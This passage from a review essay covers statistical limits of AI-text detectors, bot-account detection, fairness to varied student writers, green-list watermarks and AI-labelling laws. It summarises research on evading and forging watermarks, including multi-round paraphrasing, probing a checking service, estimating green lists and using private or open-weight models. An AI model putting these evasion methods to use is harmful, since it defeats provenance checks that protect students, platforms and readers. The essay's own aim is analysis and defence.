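The method loses the benefit of averaging when it is applied to one text at a time. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) uses the same model to identify individual reviews that may have had AI help. For a single text, the most probable AI share is always 0% or 100%, so the calculation becomes an approximate likelihood-ratio detector and makes the same kinds of errors. Single reviews were difficult to judge at the time of the original study. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is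 Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, found that Originality.ai caught only 59% of reviews by GPT-4o at a false positive rate of 5%. Their own method caught 97%, but it had to generate an AI review of the same paper for comparison.

With more accurate detectors, researchers can also classify every text and count the results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) did this with an earlier version of Pangram. As a check, the researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors agreed on 88.2% of them, and most of the disagreements were over articles that only Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero classified 402 of the 1,000 articles as AI, even with its "mixed" label counted as AI, so the estimated AI share of this sample would be 50% with Pangram and 40% with GPTZero.

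## What does the argument imply for controlling misuse of AI text?

Chakraborty and colleagues begin by listing harms, including fake news, plagiarism, deceptive product reviews and attempts to sway political debate. They hope detectors will help curb such misuse, and they recommend more robust watermarks and fairer detectors that pool many samples. The paper proposes no law or policy, so the practical consequences must be inferred from its theorem.

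The theorem is about whether a person or a model wrote a text, not whether anyone misused AI. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a model that helps people with moderate English skills may write differently from humans, so its output should also be detectable. A detector could flag that output as readily as propaganda. Whether the use was wrong depends on the rules of the school, shop or platform.

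### Which kinds of misuse supply enough text?

The theorem needs many samples that the investigator knows to come from one source. Cases of misuse differ widely in this respect.

| Case | Text available | Known to share a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Social media account | Often hundreds of posts | Usually, unless a person and a model share the account |
| Network of propaganda accounts | Often thousands of posts | Only after investigators have linked the accounts by other means |
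| Product reviews | One or a few per account | No, because a product's reviews come from many accounts |
| Student essay or job application | One document | Yes, but there is only one sample |

A shop could pool all the reviews of a product and estimate what share AI wrote, but it still would not know which reviews to delete.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays, and the same limit applies to job applications and single reviews. They also point out that a person may write some of a bot account's posts. This makes detection harder but does not rule it out, because the total variation distance for a single post is proportional to the share of posts that AI writes.

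In the running example, 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts end with a question, and reaching an AUROC of 0.99 takes about 270 posts. If AI writes only half of an account's posts, 50% of them will end with a question, and the number of posts needed rises to about 1,080. If AI writes a tenth of them, the number needed is about 27,000, more than most accounts will ever publish.

An investigator can do better by finding when a model took over. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, a method that looks for sudden changes of style in an account's timeline. Such a change may mean that the owner has sold or automated the account.

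### Evidence from AI-run accounts

Real detectors have not yet matched the theory on accounts with many posts. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used two datasets. One contains 1,140 AI-run Twitter accounts, averaging 131 posts each, and 1,140 human accounts. The other comes from a simulated social network. The system runs two AI-text detectors on every post, summarises the scores for each account, and combines them with the account's profile and activity data.

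The full system classified 98.5% of accounts correctly on the first dataset and 97.5% on the second. When it used only the scores from the posts, its accuracy fell to 82% and 80%. The published figures imply that this posts-only version wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human accounts in the first dataset.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns an ideal detector. Wang and colleagues reduced each account's posts to a few statistics, such as the average and maximum score. More posts make an average more precise, but they cannot recover information missing from the detector's scores.

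Profile information alone gave accuracies of 98.5% and 99%. These figures may be too high, at least for the first dataset. Its human accounts came from older collections, several dated 2017 to 2019, so details such as an account's creation date could partly reveal which collection it came from.

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) also found that account history identified bots better than text did. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, features such as account age and follower counts gave an AUROC of 0.977, against 0.830 for text. The text features were simple counts, such as length and number of links, taken from one profile description and one post, so the study provides little evidence about pooling. But a platform would be unwise to rely on text alone, because when Katyal altered the bots' posts to look more ordinary, the text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.842 to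 0.785, while the account-history classifier was essentially unaffected. Operators can still buy old accounts or build them up slowly.

Attackers can also change the model. For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. Detection worked under the usual research assumptions about access to the model, but far less well when the attacker kept a fine-tuned model private. More text may still help in such cases. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) found that deliberately disguised text could pass as human in a single document, but could be distinguished from human writing again as the number of documents grew.

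### How many flags are right?

When misuse is rare, most of the essays that even a good detector flags can be human-written. In an example from Schnell, a detector flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones, and 1% of essays come from AI. Among 10,000 essays, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are right. If half of the essays came from AI, 95% of its flags would be right.

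Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of wrongly flagged human essays to about 10, and about 91% of the detector's flags would be right. But with a single essay, a teacher can lower the rate only by finding a better detector or accepting that more AI essays will get through.

A platform can also wait for more posts. Suppose it scans a million accounts, of which 10,000 are AI-run, and the posts differ as in the question example. At 540 posts per account, enough to catch 99% of the AI accounts at a false positive rate of 1%, the ideal detector would raise 9,900 correct flags and 9,900 false ones. At about 900 posts per account, it could catch the same share at a false positive rate of 0.01%, with only about 99 false flags. This is probably the theorem's most useful consequence for moderation, but it assumes that every human account follows the same distribution.

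### When nobody knows the writer's style

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, by N. A. Garland, challenges the assumption in both theorems that AI text can be compared with a single known human distribution. A university has thousands of students who each write differently, and the person marking an essay usually doesn't know how its author normally writes.

Suppose 10% of students write within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of AI output, and a detector catches 80% of AI essays. Because TV limits the gap between the true and false positive rates, the false positive rate for each of these students is at least 80% − 5% = 75%. Even if the detector never flags anyone else, it will falsely flag at least 10% × 75% = 7.5% of honest essays on average, or 750 out of 10,000.

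A university could instead insist that no student face a false positive rate above 1%. If the student whose writing is closest to AI output is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from it, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

The mathematics is sound, but Garland chose the 10% and the 0.05 for illustration, and nobody has measured them. To argue that they are plausible, the paper cites a 2023 finding that detectors flagged 61.3% of a set of essays by non-native English writers. That shows those detectors were poor, and a better one might have told the essays apart from AI text. The paper also cites the TV estimates of Sadasivan and colleagues, but these were lower bounds for GPT-2, and a lower bound cannot show that a distance is small.

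Recent results suggest that the overlap is tiny in at least some populations. Pangram caught 97% of AI documents without flagging any of 9,687 human ones, though its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, Garland's formula implies that at most about 1 in 3,000 of those human documents came from writers within 0.05 of the AI text. But the documents came from benchmarks rather than a student body, and may include few by second-language writers answering the same narrow question. Garland sensibly recommends that universities test a detector on confirmed human work from each group of students, and for each type of assignment, before using it.

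Collecting more of a person's writing does not necessarily prevent false flags and can make them more likely. Suppose one person naturally ends 53% of their posts with a question, and a detector based only on the human average of 45% flags anyone above 50%. The detector wrongly flags this person about 69% of the time with 100 posts and about 97% of the time with 1,000.

If the detector had this person's own rate, it could compare 53% with 55%, but it would need about 6,700 posts to reach an AUROC of 0.99. A platform can reduce false flags by ignoring small differences from the human average, but it will then miss AI accounts that differ only slightly from that average.

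More samples therefore help only if some of them show how the individual writes. Garland suggests building a profile from a student's earlier work, which makes the unknown distribution partly known. That work has to be the student's own and come from similar tasks, because a timed exam may be a poor guide to how they write a take-home essay. Drafts and oral examinations show how a student produced the work and whether they understand it, so they remain useful even if the finished text is indistinguishable from AI output. Garland concludes that a detection score should never be the only evidence in a misconduct case.

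### What watermarks change

A developer can enlarge δ instead of collecting more text. Chakraborty and colleagues mainly suggest doing this with a watermark. They also mention an indirect way, training models to avoid the biased language that people use, but a propagandist would have strong reason to undo that training.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) studies the green-list scheme in detail. In its usual setting, each green list contains a quarter of the vocabulary, chosen by a secret function of the preceding text. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 50 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 6. A passage with 90 would be more than six standard deviations above the average.

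The green lists don't depend on anyone's writing habits, so a student whose prose resembles AI output should still use about 25% green tokens, although repeated phrases can distort the count. Garland presents watermarking as a response to improving models, but watermarking would also reduce the overlap between AI text and individual students' writing.

Paraphrasing weakens a watermark, but reworded text often keeps some of the original word sequences. If the share of green tokens is 25% × (1 + ε), a text should reach z standard deviations above the average after about 3z²/ε² tokens. For z = 4, that is 48 tokens if half are green and 1,200 if only 30% are. The required length grows as 1/ε², much as the number of samples in Theorem 1 grows as 1/δ².

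When volunteers rewrote watermarked text to remove the watermark, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could usually still detect it after about 800 tokens, the length of a long essay or a few dozen short posts, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Sadasivan and colleagues used a stronger attack, with up to five rounds of machine paraphrasing. On passages of about 300 tokens, two rounds pushed the detection rate below 50% at a false positive rate of 1%. On passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector performed close to chance after the attack.

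Only someone with the key can run the test. If the developer publishes the key, attackers can use it to remove or forge the watermark. If the developer keeps it secret and offers a checking service, attackers can try several paraphrases and keep the one that scores lowest. Using this method, Sadasivan and colleagues cut the detection rate from 99.8% to 4.0% in one experiment.

They also forged the watermark without the key. They queried a watermarked model a million times and estimated the green lists for 181 common words, which let people write passages that the detector labelled as watermarked. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the pattern is present, but someone may have put it there to discredit the developer.

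Kirchenbauer's group had objected that the upper bound on AUROC has a pseudorandomness loophole. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no feasible detector can exploit the loophole without knowing the generator's seed, which a user can randomise. A watermark avoids this problem because its detector holds the secret key.

The largest gap is text from unmarked models. Sadasivan and colleagues note that watermarking has to cover all the major models, or an adversary will choose one without it. Open-weight models are especially hard to cover because anyone can download them. This kind of watermark is added as the model chooses each token, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave that step out. Watermarks are therefore more likely to catch a student who copies from a popular chatbot than a propagandist with a private model. Detecting the propagandist depends more on the length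 of the account's history.

### Legal duties to mark AI text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's input substantially unchanged. It covers open-source systems, but it cannot stop a user from switching off a watermark.

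China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, call for visible labels on AI-generated text that might mislead the public and for hidden labels in a file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A watermark in the wording can survive copying, but visible labels and metadata are lost when someone copies only the body of the text, so they don't change δ for the words that a teacher or moderator eventually sees.
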